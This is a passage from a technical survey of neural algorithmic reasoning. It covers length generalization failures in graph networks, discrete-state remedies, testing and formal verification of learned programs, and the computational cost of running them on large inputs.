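With a false degree of about 15, all six networks also flooded on mazes, where the true degree is about 2. With a false degree of 8, all 23 networks were exact on all 21 test sets. This also corrected the errors on the shallow random graphs with 800 nodes, where the networks had got an average of 58% of nodes right.

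A network might instead count steps and mark everything after a certain number. To test this, the researchers gave seed 13 a degree of 8 for the first 32 steps and then the true degrees. A step counter would have flooded at step 33, and a state that moves only when the degree is high would have flooded at step 48. Seed 13 flooded at step 40. By a criterion set in advance, none of the six networks was a counter. Three fitted the second explanation, and three, including seed 13, fell in between.

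The second route appeared in the benchmark's own networks, which receive no degree and take the maximum of the messages instead of the average. Three of the seven GIN networks and one of the ten PGN networks that fitted small graphs flooded on the longest chains of cliques. Each network began to flood at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, so degree cannot explain it. The researchers did not find the cause. One GIN network flooded from step 18 or 19 on 199 of 200 Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes. On most of the benchmark's other test graphs, the search ends before such a late flood could begin.

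### Which remedies worked

The table shows how many of the 23 networks with a degree input failed on the longest chains of cliques after each change.

| Change | Networks that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Leave out the degree in training | 0 |
| Set the degree to 8 after training | 0 |
| Reset the state every four steps after training | 1 |
| Block gradients between steps | 0 |
| Add 200 dense graphs to the training data | 0 |
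| Add 2,000 deep but sparse grids | 1 |
| Add the progressive loss | 5 |
| Start half of each training batch from random states | 1 |

Blocking the gradients stops training from tracing errors back through earlier steps, so each step learns only from its own hint. The difference between six failures and none has a p-value of 0.031, or 0.16 after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Three of these networks also flooded when the researchers raised the degree input to about 18 or more.

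Blocking gradients did not prevent failures in a version that had no degree input and summed the neighbours' states instead of averaging them. Of 23 such networks, 10 failed with blocked gradients and 15 without. Some flooded, while others stalled and marked nodes too late or never. A sum grows with the number of neighbours, so it can push the state outside its training range, just as the degree input does.

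Adding dense graphs to the training data worked even when they were no deeper than the original training graphs. The sparse grids were up to 26 steps deep, but training with them left one flood and lowered accuracy on the dense 800-node graphs from 58% to 44%. The original training data mainly lacked high-degree nodes. All these results come from a single algorithm, and neither route explains the failures of networks with a different state update.

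### States that cannot drift

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova prevent drift by restricting each node and edge to one state from a fixed list after every step, as in Wei's grid of cells. They also use *hard* attention, where each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. The message does not grow with the node's degree, and attention is not diluted across many neighbours on a large graph.

Edge weights and distances can take too many values for a fixed list of states, so the network stores them separately from its state. It can detect which edge has the smallest or largest value, and it can select whether to keep a number, add one to it, or send it along an edge. For example, if a node is at distance 7 and an edge has weight 3, the network selects the operation that combines them, and ordinary addition gives 10. The network doesn't have to learn addition or hold the distance in its state.

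The researchers trained networks on the hints of all six SALSA-CLRS tasks, using graphs of up to 16 nodes. With five seeds per task, every network got every random test graph completely right at all sizes up to 1,600 nodes. A single network that learned all six tasks was also perfect. Without the discrete states, the same design did no better than the benchmark's networks. He and Wu's finite-situations explanation applies here because the states and messages have only finitely many combinations.

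This method depends on hints. None of the discrete networks trained on breadth-first search without hints was perfect, even on the validation graphs. The best networks used their k states to number the layers around the source and failed at distances greater than k. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states, so the networks had spare states to count with.

### A shortcut in insertion sort

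Hints also fail to teach the algorithm if the network doesn't use them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network to sort lists of 16 numbers. Its error fell quickly on the final answers but barely fell on the hints.

The researchers then applied the network's output decoder to its internal state after each step. After four steps, the decoder already produced a correctly sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, while insertion sort never finished before step 14. The network had found another way to work out the order, perhaps helped by the direct links between all elements, which the full-view sorting controller of Li and colleagues also had.

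Mylonas and Spyropoulos replaced this design with a chain in which each element exchanges messages only with its two neighbours. Six discrete states mark the roles in the algorithm, such as the number being inserted and the number to its left. The network receives the result of each comparison and learns when to swap two numbers and how to move the roles along the chain.

In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the 3 swaps places with the 6 and then with the 4. It stops next to the 2, and the algorithm moves on to the 7. The information that the insertion has ended must reach the element holding the 7, several places away. An extra *virtual node* therefore gathers information from the whole chain and sends it to every element.

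After training on lists of 16, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128. A list of 128 is only 8 times as long as the training lists, but sorting a random one takes about 4,200 steps, compared with about 75 for a list of 16. The network had discrete states, but it sorted no lists, even at length 16, when trained without a separate signal that marked the end of each insertion for the virtual node.

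The design therefore already contains much of insertion sort, including the comparisons, the roles and the signal for the end of each insertion. It may also fail at some size above 128, because the virtual node uses ordinary attention, which could spread too thin over a very long chain.

### Good answers to hard problems

Some graph problems have no known fast algorithm for finding the best answer. One is *minimum vertex cover*, where every node has a weight and the task is to find the lightest set of nodes that touches every edge. A fast approximation algorithm finds a cover at most about twice as heavy as the best one.

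In each round, the algorithm divides each node's remaining weight equally among its uncovered edges. For each of these edges, it then subtracts the smaller of the two shares from the remaining weight of both end nodes. A node joins the cover when it has no weight left. Suppose nodes A, B and C form a path and weigh 3, 2 and 4. B's share is 1 for each of its two edges, while A's is 3 and C's is 4. The smaller share on both edges is 1, so the algorithm subtracts 1 from B's weight twice, leaving 0. B joins the cover and touches both edges, so the algorithm stops.

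*Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) trained a network on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, using both the steps of this algorithm and the best possible answers, which ordinary software can find quickly for small graphs. The table shows the average total weight of the network's answers divided by the weight of the algorithm's answers, so lower is better and 1 means equally good.

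| Training signal for vertex cover | 16 nodes | 128 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's steps and best answers | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Algorithm's steps only | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Best answers only | 1.142 | 1.099 | 1.095 |

At 64 times the training size, the network was still about 4% better than its teacher, but only when trained with both signals. On hitting set, a related problem, it was 1.1% better than the algorithm at 16 nodes but 2.7% worse at 1,024.

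These ratios do not show how close the answers are to the best possible ones. He and Vitercik prove that some setting of the weights reproduces the algorithm exactly and so has its guarantee, but training may not find that setting. Success is also easier here than in exact search, because a cover with one unnecessary node is slightly heavier but still valid. If the network leaves an edge uncovered, ordinary code adds nodes until the cover is complete, though this was rarely necessary.

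This network also receives each node's degree, which the algorithm requires. Its stable results on vertex cover show that such an input does not always harm performance on larger graphs.

### What small graphs can guarantee

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues prove in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) that a network trained on a small set of examples can give approximately correct answers on graphs of any size. Their proof requires the network's output to change only gradually as its input changes, which a penalty on the weights can enforce. It also requires a finite set of training examples such that every possible input is close to one of them. A network that is nearly right on those examples is then nearly right on every input.

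Networks that average their messages or take the largest or smallest value can meet these conditions. The guarantee does not cover networks that add messages, because a sum can count a node's neighbours. A node can have any number of neighbours, so no finite set of examples comes close to every possible count. The theorem does not show that such networks must fail, but it is consistent with the failures that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found with sums.

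The most concrete result concerns the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. The source starts at distance 0 and all other nodes at a very large number. In each round, every node v replaces its distance x_v with

the smallest of x_v and x_u + w(u, v) over all neighbours u

where w(u, v) is the weight of the edge. For K rounds, a training set of K + 1 carefully chosen paths is enough. If the training loss comes within ε of its minimum, for any ε below 1/2, then the network's error on a distance x is at most ε(x + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 9 would be off by at most 0.1.

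The graph can have any number of nodes and any degree, but the number of rounds stays fixed. A network trained for three rounds finds only paths of up to three edges, so the theorem does not cover the deep searches in which floods occur. The edge weights in the training set also grow exponentially with K. In experiments with two and three rounds, the error stayed at about 0.003 on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss, although gradient descent did so in these tests.

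The source node also has to be marked in the input. Wittig and colleagues prove that a standard graph network cannot compute shortest distances without this mark, and in their experiments the error without it was between 0.84 and 0.99.

For some algorithms, a fixed number of rounds is enough however deep the graph is. PageRank scores a node by the scores of its neighbours, and each round multiplies the remaining error by a damping factor below 1. With a factor of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. Exact breadth-first search needs more rounds on deeper graphs, because reaching a node 400 steps away takes 400 rounds.

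## How can anyone tell that a learned program is always right?

A program that adds two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all. There are about 2 × 10^3010 pairs of 5,000-bit numbers, and a claim about numbers of every length covers infinitely many pairs. Tests can only sample these, so showing that the program adds every pair correctly requires a proof.

### Passing every random test

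Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of random inputs. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is

(1 − p)^n

With 100 tests and a failure rate of 2.95%, this chance is 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely. A tester who sees 100 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2.95%. For n passes, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

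Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this formula for side effects in small medical trials, where researchers need to avoid calling a treatment harmless just because none of a few patients were harmed. When the number of tests, n, is more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Random tests passed | Highest failure rate consistent with this (95% confidence) | Example |
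|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Wei's parity network at a million bits |
| 10 | 26% | The adding controllers of Papazov and colleagues at 5,000 digits |
| 50 | 5.8% | Wei's multiplication network at 4,096 bits |
| 100 | 2.95% | Li and colleagues' sorting controllers at 100,000 elements |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. The formula also holds only if the tester did not choose the network based on its test results. If nine networks each fail on 26% of inputs, there is a 37% chance that at least one passes all ten tests.

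The formula is too pessimistic for some kinds of mistake, because it counts a 5,000-digit sum as a single test. Ten such sums contain 50,000 columns, so each of the 200 situations in decimal addition comes up about 250 times. A network that always mishandles one of them will almost certainly fail. Ten long sums are therefore a good test for mistakes that depend on a single column, but they can easily miss those that depend on a rare pattern across many columns.

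### Carry chains and repeated digits

A carry chain starts in a column whose digits produce a carry by themselves and continues through neighbouring columns that only pass it on. According to Alon (2012), in *Minimizing the number of carries in addition*, two random digits in base b produce a carry with probability (b − 1)/2b, which is 45% in decimal. A column passes on a carry without producing its own only if its digits add up to 9, as 10 of the 100 digit pairs do. The chance that a chain of at least 1,000 columns starts in a given column is therefore

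0.45 × 0.1^999 = 4.5 × 10^−1000

A sum of two 5,000-digit numbers has 4,001 places where such a chain could start, so the chance that it contains one is at most 1.8 × 10^−996. In binary, a column starts a chain with probability 1/4 and passes on a carry with probability 1/2, so the chance is at most about 2 × 10^−298. No realistic number of random tests would include such a case. The longest chain in a random 5,000-digit sum is typically four or five columns in decimal and about eleven in binary.

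Long carries are rare in random tests, so the Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever could pass such tests at 2,000 bits while networks of the same kind failed on long carries that Price and colleagues constructed. Structured probes, such as numbers that repeat a single digit, deliberately include these rare cases.

The right test depends on how the program works. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) points out that a long row of carries can consist of several short chains. Adding 0101 and 1111 in binary produces a carry in all four columns, but these form two chains of two columns each. Similarly, every column of 999…9 + 111…1 produces its own carry, so a program that adds column by column never has to pass one on. A better test for such a program could be adding 1 to 999…9, where the carry from the last column has to pass through all the others.

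The controllers of Papazov and colleagues instead add the digits of the second number to a running total one at a time. When they add the first 1 to 999…9, every 9 turns into a 0 and the carry passes through every digit, so repeated digits do test long carries for these controllers. Repeated digits also make the controller read the same symbol thousands of times in a row, which may expose slow drift in its state.

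### Two measures of length

Papazov and colleagues report two lengths for each controller. *Uniform length generalization* (ULG) is the length at which the controller gets every action right on ten random pairs of numbers with that many digits. *Robust length generalization* (RLG) also requires the controller to get every action right on all pairs of numbers of that length made of one repeated digit. There are four such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal.

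The two measures can differ widely. After 500,000 training updates, a gated recurrent unit trained on binary addition had a ULG of 5,000 digits, the maximum in these tests, but an RLG of only 526. After 900,000 updates, both measures were 5,000. A tester who used only random numbers would have seen no difference between the two versions.

To find these lengths, a search program tries the maximum first and stops if the controller passes. Otherwise it tries shorter lengths, repeatedly halving the remaining range. This saves time but assumes that a controller that passes at one length also passes at all shorter ones. Some neural programs break this assumption, such as the improved Neural GPUs of Freivalds and Liepins, which sometimes failed on short numbers. A controller with an RLG of 5,000 therefore passed at 5,000 digits but may still fail at some shorter lengths. Both numbers in each test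 pair also had the same length, so the test did not include sums such as a 5,000-digit number plus a three-digit one.

### Testing with the expert's readings

These tests use teacher forcing, so the controller keeps receiving the symbols the expert reads, even after a mistake. A perfect score still means that the controller would have been right on its own. Both start by reading the same cell. If the controller writes the same symbol and makes the same move as the expert, it leaves the same grid and arrives at the same cell, so on its own it would next read the symbol that the test supplies. Its hidden state would also be the same, because that depends only on the symbols it has read. The same argument applies to every later step until both stop.

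One mistake breaks this chain of reasoning. The expert takes 26 steps to add 1 + 1 in binary. At step 12, it reaches the plus sign that marks the current column and moves up to the running total. Suppose a controller moves left there but gets every other action right. The test still takes the next reading from the expert's run, so the controller scores 25 out of 26, or 96%. Running on its own, it would be on an empty stretch of the grid after the mistake and might keep moving left forever.

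A high partial score is even weaker evidence of correctness on long runs. In a 50-million-step addition, a controller that gets 99.9999% of its actions right still makes about 50 mistakes. A low score does not prove the answer would be wrong either, because the controller may have found a different method. The sorting controllers that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning took different steps from their teacher and still sorted every test list.

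The argument also requires the controller to do exactly the same arithmetic in both cases. The tests of the DFSTs, the main controllers of Papazov and colleagues, used the parallel calculation. A step-by-step run can round slightly differently, and it also rescales the state along the way. A perfect score in the parallel test is therefore strong evidence that the step-by-step version is correct, but not quite a guarantee. The simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units ran step by step in the tests, so this difference does not affect them.

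### Why no test length is always enough

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers on an unlimited grid, a length L such that two controllers that agree on all inputs up to L must agree on every input. If a tester could calculate L, a finite test would show whether the two controllers always agree.

The proof uses Turing's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program N and input w, we can build two controllers that respond to an input of n symbols by simulating N on w for n steps. The controllers make the same moves during the simulation, then finish with different actions if N stopped within those n steps and with the same action otherwise.

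The two controllers agree on every input exactly when N never stops. For example, if N stops after a million steps, they agree on every input shorter than a million symbols and disagree on all others. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a sufficient test length L for this pair. We could then run both controllers on every input up to length L, which would take a finite time because each run ends. N never stops if the controllers agree on all these inputs, and stops otherwise. We could therefore decide whether N stops, which Turing proved impossible in general.

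The lemma applies even if the tester has the complete rule tables of both controllers. The difficulty comes from the grid, which gives a small controller unlimited memory. For machines without a store to write on, a sufficient test length can exist. Chen and colleagues give a bound of 18 symbols for two ten-state automata. There are about 1.1 × 10^18 sequences of up to 18 decimal digits, so comparing the automata's rule tables is much faster than testing them all. The tester also has to know the number of states, and a DFST that stores its state as eleven 32-bit numbers could in principle have about 9 × 10^105 of them.

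A finite test also exists in principle for the fixed-precision transformers that Yang and colleagues studied. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives an upper limit on both the number and the length of the examples needed for two restricted kinds of program in C-RASP, the counting language. The number of examples required grows exponentially with the size of the shortest program for the task. This limit is exponentially lower than the earlier one, but still far too high to be practical for any large program.

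A controller that passes every test at 5,000 digits can therefore still follow a wrong rule. The false adding controller that Papazov and colleagues built uses its three extra states to count the digits of the first number, and it stops at the fourth. With 5,000 extra states, the same construction would pass every test at 5,000 digits and fail whenever the first number had 5,001. The lemma means that no single method can rule out such a rule for all controllers. It leaves open a proof for a particular controller, but that proof has to use the controller's specific properties.

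### Checking every call of a recursive program

Cai and colleagues proved that their recursive programs are right on every valid input by checking a finite number of cases. A recursive program has *base cases*, which it solves directly, and *reduction rules*, which turn any other problem into a smaller one. For the addition program, the base case is a column with no digits left, where the program returns. Under the reduction rule, the program adds the current column, writes the carry above the next one, moves the pointers one column to the left and calls itself on the rest.

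If the program handles the base case correctly, and each reduction correctly leaves a sum with one column fewer, then the program is right for numbers of every length. This follows by ordinary induction on the number of columns. We still have to check that the network has learned both the base case and the reduction.

The check is finite because, with the hidden state reset at each call, the network's choices depend only on what it has seen since that call began. Let V be the set of all sequences of observations that can occur within one call on a valid input. The theorem to check is

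for every sequence i in V, M(i) = P(i)

where M(i) is the network's next instruction after the sequence i and P(i) is the correct program's. In the non-recursive version, one call runs through the whole sum, so V contains infinitely many sequences and no finite check covers them.

To find V, Cai and colleagues started from every observation the main program could receive at the beginning of a valid problem and followed the correct program from there. They worked out how each subprogram's first observation determines its last, and continued until no new sequences appeared. They then looked for a *verification set*, a collection of actual problems that together produce every sequence in V.

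For addition, the verification set contains 20,181 sums. A single column has only 200 situations, but the instructions that write the carry and move the pointers let the network read parts of two neighbouring columns in one call. The four digits in two columns and an incoming carry make 20,000 combinations, which probably account for most of the set. To produce an incoming carry, Cai and colleagues put 1 + 9 in the column to the right. They also included cases in which the left column is empty. The set covers pairs of numbers with the same number of digits and no leading zeros, though they say a somewhat larger set would remove these limits.

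| Task | Largest training input | Verification set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort (with comparisons instead of digits) | 7 elements | one list of 10 elements |
| Topological sort | 7 nodes | 73 graphs |
| Quick sort | 5 elements | one list of 10 elements |

The trained networks passed every check. A single list can be enough to check sorting because the network receives only a few yes-or-no facts at a time, and sorting ten elements takes enough calls to produce every possible sequence of those facts. For quick sort, the list 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7 covers all of V. An ordinary test on this list would show only that the program sorts ten numbers. Proving that it sorts lists of any length also requires the argument that longer lists produce no new sequences.

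A mistake is also most likely in that argument. If V leaves out a sequence that can occur, the network may fail on it despite passing the whole verification set. Cai and colleagues worked out V largely by hand, and small changes to the program made this much harder. An earlier version of their quick sort generalized just as well in experiments, but it had more functions and observations, so they replaced it with one that was easier to analyse. The method is also impractical when the network's inputs are images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech, because V could then be enormous or infinite.

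The main advantage of this approach is that the proof applies to the trained network itself. Each call starts from the same hidden state, so when the network receives a sequence from V during a long sum, it repeats the calculation it performed in the check. Rounding errors cannot build up from one call to the next, provided the computer does the arithmetic the same way.

### Turning a network into a table of rules

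Papazov and colleagues' controllers keep their hidden state for the entire run, so this method does not work on them. The researchers instead extracted a small finite-state machine from each network and proved that the machine is correct. They used two extraction methods, neither of which requires knowing the expert's internal states.

The first method groups similar hidden states. The trained controller runs on its own on a sample of inputs, and a program records each hidden state, the symbol read, the action taken and the next hidden state. It then links any two hidden states within a threshold distance ε of each other. States connected by a chain of such links form a group, which becomes one state of the new machine. For example, if a controller stored a carry as a single number and the recorded values were 0.98, 0.95 and 0.03, a threshold of 0.125 would put the first two in one group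 and the third in another.

The groups must form a table of rules in which every recorded combination of group and symbol has exactly one action and one next group. If the controller takes different actions on the same symbol from two states in one group, the threshold was too large, and the program halves it and starts again. If one group and one symbol lead to several groups, the program merges those groups and repeats the check. Once the table meets the requirement, a final step merges states that behave identically. Combinations that never occurred in the sample remain blank.

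The second method applies to the variant of the controller that stores its transitions and actions as probabilities. After normal training, the researchers trained it for another 5,000 updates with a growing penalty on uncertain probabilities. For each list of probabilities, the penalty is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The penalty for a list of probabilities is zero if one probability is 1 and the others are 0. It is 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for two equal probabilities. The researchers raised the penalty's weight from 0.00001 to 100,000, which pushed every list very close to a definite choice. They then took the most probable next state and action in each case as the rule.

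| Task | States in the expert | States after grouping | States after sharpening the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | not available |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | not available |
| Running programs from a table | 15 | 44 | 28 |

The second method cannot be used for the decimal tasks because this variant could not fit their training data. All the extracted machines have more states than the expert, so the networks did not simply copy the expert's internal organisation. A proof of correctness therefore has to show that two different machines behave the same way.

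### Proving the extracted machine correct

The proof divides the expert's work into *phases*. A phase combines the expert's state with some information about where it is in the procedure, such as "passing a carry to the left" or "returning to the marker". Binary addition has 27 phases. For each phase, the proof lists the states that the extracted machine can be in.

A program can then check each phase separately. For each symbol that can occur in a phase, the extracted machine must write the same symbol as the expert, make the same move and end up in a state listed for the next phase. When a carry meets a 1, for example, both machines write 0, move left and remain in the carrying phase. When it meets a 0 or a blank cell, both write 1 and move down to begin the return. There are 50 such checks for the 22-state adding machine and 1,509 for decimal multiplication.

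Both machines start on the same grid, in the same cell and in the same phase. If they match up to some step, they read the same symbol next, and the checks guarantee that they take the same action and move to matching states. By induction, they match at every step of every run. For example, a carry that crosses a million columns uses the same check a million times.

This argument works only if the list of phases and possible symbols covers everything that can happen on a valid input. The proof establishes this with facts about the grid that remain true throughout the run. Suppose the numbers to add are A and B, and the binary digits of B are b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, starting from the right. After the expert has processed k of these digits, the running total is

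A + b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 2^(k−1) · b_(k−1)

The next round adds 2^k · b_k, so when no digits remain, the total is A + B. The positions on the grid follow fixed rules too. If the second number has n digits, the expert always carries a digit n + 1 cells back to the marker. This distance is at least two cells, so the first two cells it reads on the way are always blank. Facts like these show that the run never reaches the combinations the extracted table has no entry for.

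Papazov and colleagues give eight such proofs, five for the machines they obtained by grouping and three for those they obtained by sharpening. The arithmetic proofs cover all numbers with at least one digit, including pairs of unequal length and numbers with leading zeros. The machines that run programs from a table correctly simulate every Turing machine with binary input, provided the input is not empty. The machine from grouping needs this restriction because its table has no rule for starting on a blank cell, but the one from sharpening also handles empty inputs.

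The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. Software confirms each transition, while the arguments about the grid and the induction are ordinary written mathematics.

### Carrying the proof over to the network

These proofs apply to the extracted machines, each of which is a finite table of rules. They apply to the original network only if it always acts like the machine, which requires a further assumption.

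Machines obtained by grouping rely on the assumption that more runs would never change the table, meaning that every new hidden state would fit into an existing group and every new transition would already be in the table. For binary addition, the table stopped changing after the fourth of 100 sample inputs, but for decimal multiplication it kept changing until input 1,870 of 2,000.

This evidence is again a finite sample. In binary addition, the last 96 inputs left the table unchanged. By the formula for random tests, the chance that another input of the same kind would change it could still be about 3%. The sample contained numbers of at most ten digits, so it also provides little evidence about hidden states that drift only during very long runs. The successful tests at 5,000 digits make such drift less likely, but those tests used the parallel arithmetic, while extraction used the step-by-step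 version.

For the machines from the second method, the assumption is more precise. If the network worked exactly like the machine, its hidden state would always have a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. The *leakage* is the sum of the differences between the actual hidden state and this ideal one. Suppose that the leakage is at most ε at every step on every input. Let μ be the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other action when the hidden state is ideal.

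Each action's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights between 0 and 1. The weights for two competing actions therefore differ by at most 1 in each place, so leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε. If rounding changes each score by at most ρ, it can lower the correct score by ρ and raise the competing one by ρ. The network always chooses the correct action if

μ > ε + 2ρ

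For example, with a lead of 0.9, leakage of at most 0.3 and rounding errors of at most 0.001, the correct action stays ahead by at least 0.598. The network then performs the same actions as the machine on every input, so the machine's proof of correctness also applies to the network.

The difficult part is showing that the leakage stays below a fixed limit however long the run. After sharpening, the most probable choice in every list of the arithmetic controllers had a probability above 1 − 1.2 × 10^−7, which is not enough for a proof. If each step moved a 1.2 × 10^−7 share of the correct state's probability to other states and none of it returned, only about 0.25% would remain after the 50 million steps of the longest addition test. In practice much of it probably returns, because different states often lead to the same next state, but Papazov and colleagues have not proved that this always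 keeps the leakage small enough.

Rounding can also help. If the probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1 in the computer's number format, multiplying by them causes no error and the leakage is zero. With longer training under a stronger penalty, the unwanted probabilities shrank to the smallest positive numbers the format can represent but did not reach zero. The discrete states that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use in graph networks avoid the problem. Anyone who needs a guarantee without this assumption for the controllers of Papazov and colleagues can run the extracted table instead of the network.

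## What does it cost to run a learned program on a huge input?

Testing an adding controller on 10,000-digit numbers instead of 5,000-digit ones would take about four times as long. The total work of a test is

number of inputs × steps per input × work per step

Each step requires computation by both the network and the environment around it. Longer inputs nearly always take more steps, and in some designs each step also takes more computation.

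### How the work grows

The table shows how the work for one input grows with the instance size n, leaving out constant factors.

| Design | Work per step | Steps | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting controller that sees every pair | n² | n | n³ |
| Sorting controller with a fixed view that swaps neighbours | constant | n² | n² |
| Sorting controller with a fixed view that runs quick sort | constant | n log n on average | n log n |
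| Neural GPU | n | n | n² |
| Transformer that reads the input once | n² | 1 | n² |
| Recurrent network or state space model | constant | n | n |
| Grid controller that adds two n-digit numbers | constant | n² | n² |

The amount of computation that the sorting controllers of Li and colleagues need depends heavily on their view. For 1,000 elements, the full view contains 999,000 comparisons, and one pass of the five-layer graph network over them takes about 10 billion multiplications. A correct run would need about 990 swaps, or 10 trillion multiplications in all. The controller with the fixed view takes about 500 times as many steps, but each step needs only about 40,000 multiplications, so it sorts the list with roughly 20 billion, a 500th as many. The full-view controller used even more computation when it failed, because a failed run continues to the limit of n² steps and so takes on the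 order of n⁴ multiplications.

A fixed-size view keeps the work per step constant only if the environment can prepare the view in constant time. In sorting, it can. In the knapsack task, some facts in the view, such as whether the remaining items could still improve on the best selection so far, take time proportional to the number of items to compute. The environment's work per step therefore grows with the input, even though the network's calculation stays the same size.

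The Neural GPU updates a grid of length n for n steps. With the original settings, a 2,000-bit problem takes about 2 trillion multiplications, nearly 10,000 times as many as a 20-bit problem. Addition takes as much computation as multiplication, because the number of steps depends only on the length of the input. Kaiser and Sutskever point out that the older Neural Turing Machine's attention has to access the entire memory at every step, so a larger memory also makes each step slower.

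A transformer's attention computes a score for every pair of symbols. Thornton and colleagues put this at about 4 × 10^12 scores for two million symbols, and they left the transformer out of their tests at that length. Storing the scores at two bytes each would take 8 terabytes, but *To Infinity and Beyond* notes that efficient software avoids storing them all, so memory grows only about linearly, though the work still grows quadratically. With 64 numbers per query, one attention head would need about 5 × 10^14 multiplications, which is several seconds of work for a modern data-centre GPU. The test would have taken a lot of computation but was possible. It would probably have added little, because a transformer with ALiBi was already doing no better than chance at 100 times the training length.

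The recurrent networks in the same study do a fixed amount of work per digit. Even so, testing 60 of them on ten sequences of two million digits each took 1.2 billion steps.

### Three days for a hundred lists

Li and colleagues allowed 24 hours for each sorting test on lists of up to 10,000 elements. At 10,000 elements, the learned quick sort averaged 338,948 steps per list, compared with 368,339 for ordinary quick sort. Both finished within the time limit, but none of the quadratic sorts did.

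The missing step counts can be estimated from runs on shorter lists. The controller that learned from insertion sort took 500,057 steps to sort 1,000 elements. Sorting 10,000 elements would take about 100 times as many steps, or 50 million. If the test used 100 lists, as most of the others did, it needed about 5 billion calls to the network. Finishing within 24 hours would have required about 58,000 calls a second.

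The actual speed was much lower. Sorting 100 lists of 100,000 elements with the learned quick sort took three days. Each list took 4,227,102 steps, so the program ran at about 1,600 steps a second. The next table uses this speed to estimate times for other tests of 100 lists, and only the three-day figure is a measurement.

| List length | Learned quick sort | Learned quadratic sort |
|---|---|---|
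| 1,000 | 26 minutes | 8.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 5.8 hours | 35 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 9.7 years |

Hand-written versions of bubble sort and insertion sort, which used the same environment but no network, did not finish at 10,000 elements either, so the network was not the only slow part. If these versions also had 100 lists to sort, the environment must have handled fewer than about 58,000 steps a second.

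### Fifty million steps for one sum

The grid controllers of Papazov and colleagues have a different problem. Each step is cheap, but the controller spends most of its steps travelling between the two numbers. Carrying n digits across n + 1 cells, and returning each time for the next, takes about 2n² steps. Adding 1 + 1 in binary takes 26 steps and adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes 50,070,010. Both counts fit the formula

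2n² + 14n + 10

The controller therefore takes about 10,000 steps per digit. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes 15,012,991 steps, or only about 15 for each of the million digit pairs that schoolbook multiplication combines.

Li and colleagues make the same criticism of Turing machines, whose heads move one cell at a time and so need many steps to reach a distant place. The universal controller avoids this by jumping directly between its bookmarks on the input and in the program table, and each jump counts as one step. In the tests, it computed the parity of 500 symbols in at most 9,295 steps. Walking from the input to the table and back for every symbol would have added about 250,000 steps. If the adding controller could jump between the two numbers too, a 5,000-digit sum would take roughly 100,000 steps instead of 50 million.

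Separate pointers also avoid the travel between the numbers. In the addition traces of *To Infinity and Beyond*, one pointer moves along each number, so the number of commands grows only linearly with the number of digits. But the Mamba model that issues these commands has about 130 million weights. Even if it generated only one symbol per digit, a 1,000-digit sum would take about 130 billion multiplications. The decimal adding controller needs far more steps for a sum of that length, two million, but each step takes only 684 multiplications, so the total is about 1.4 billion.

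### What can run in parallel

Test inputs don't depend on each other, so a computer can always process them in parallel. Whether it can also process the steps of a single run in parallel depends on whether what the controller will read is known in advance.

In a test with teacher forcing, the states of the DFST (the main controller of Papazov and colleagues) can be computed in parallel. Each symbol that the expert reads selects a known matrix, and the state after t steps is the product of the first t matrices times the starting state. A *prefix scan* computes all these products together. With eight matrices, it first multiplies neighbouring pairs, then combines the results into products of four, and then into one product of eight. A second pass fills in the products for the steps in between. According to *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025), the number of combining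 operations is proportional to the number of steps n, while the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. A run of 50 million steps would take 26 rounds in each pass.

A scan takes less time than a step-by-step run but requires more multiplications. Each step of a step-by-step run multiplies a matrix by a list of d numbers, which takes d² multiplications. A scan multiplies matrices by each other, and each product takes on the order of d³ multiplications, according to *Poolformer* (2025). The controller for decimal multiplication has 108 numbers in its state, so each product takes about 100 times as many multiplications as a single step. The scan is faster only because a GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once.

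Recurrent networks with a nonlinear update need an additional method, because their steps cannot simply be regrouped. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) uses Newton's method. The computer guesses the states at all steps, replaces the update near each guess with a linear approximation, solves the linear problem with a scan, and repeats this until the guesses nearly stop changing. For a small network and a sequence of a million steps, one forward and backward pass took 209 milliseconds on one GPU and 52 milliseconds on four. One GPU handled nearly five million steps a second, about 3,000 times the speed of the sorting test, but these times were measured during training, when the whole sequence was known in advance.

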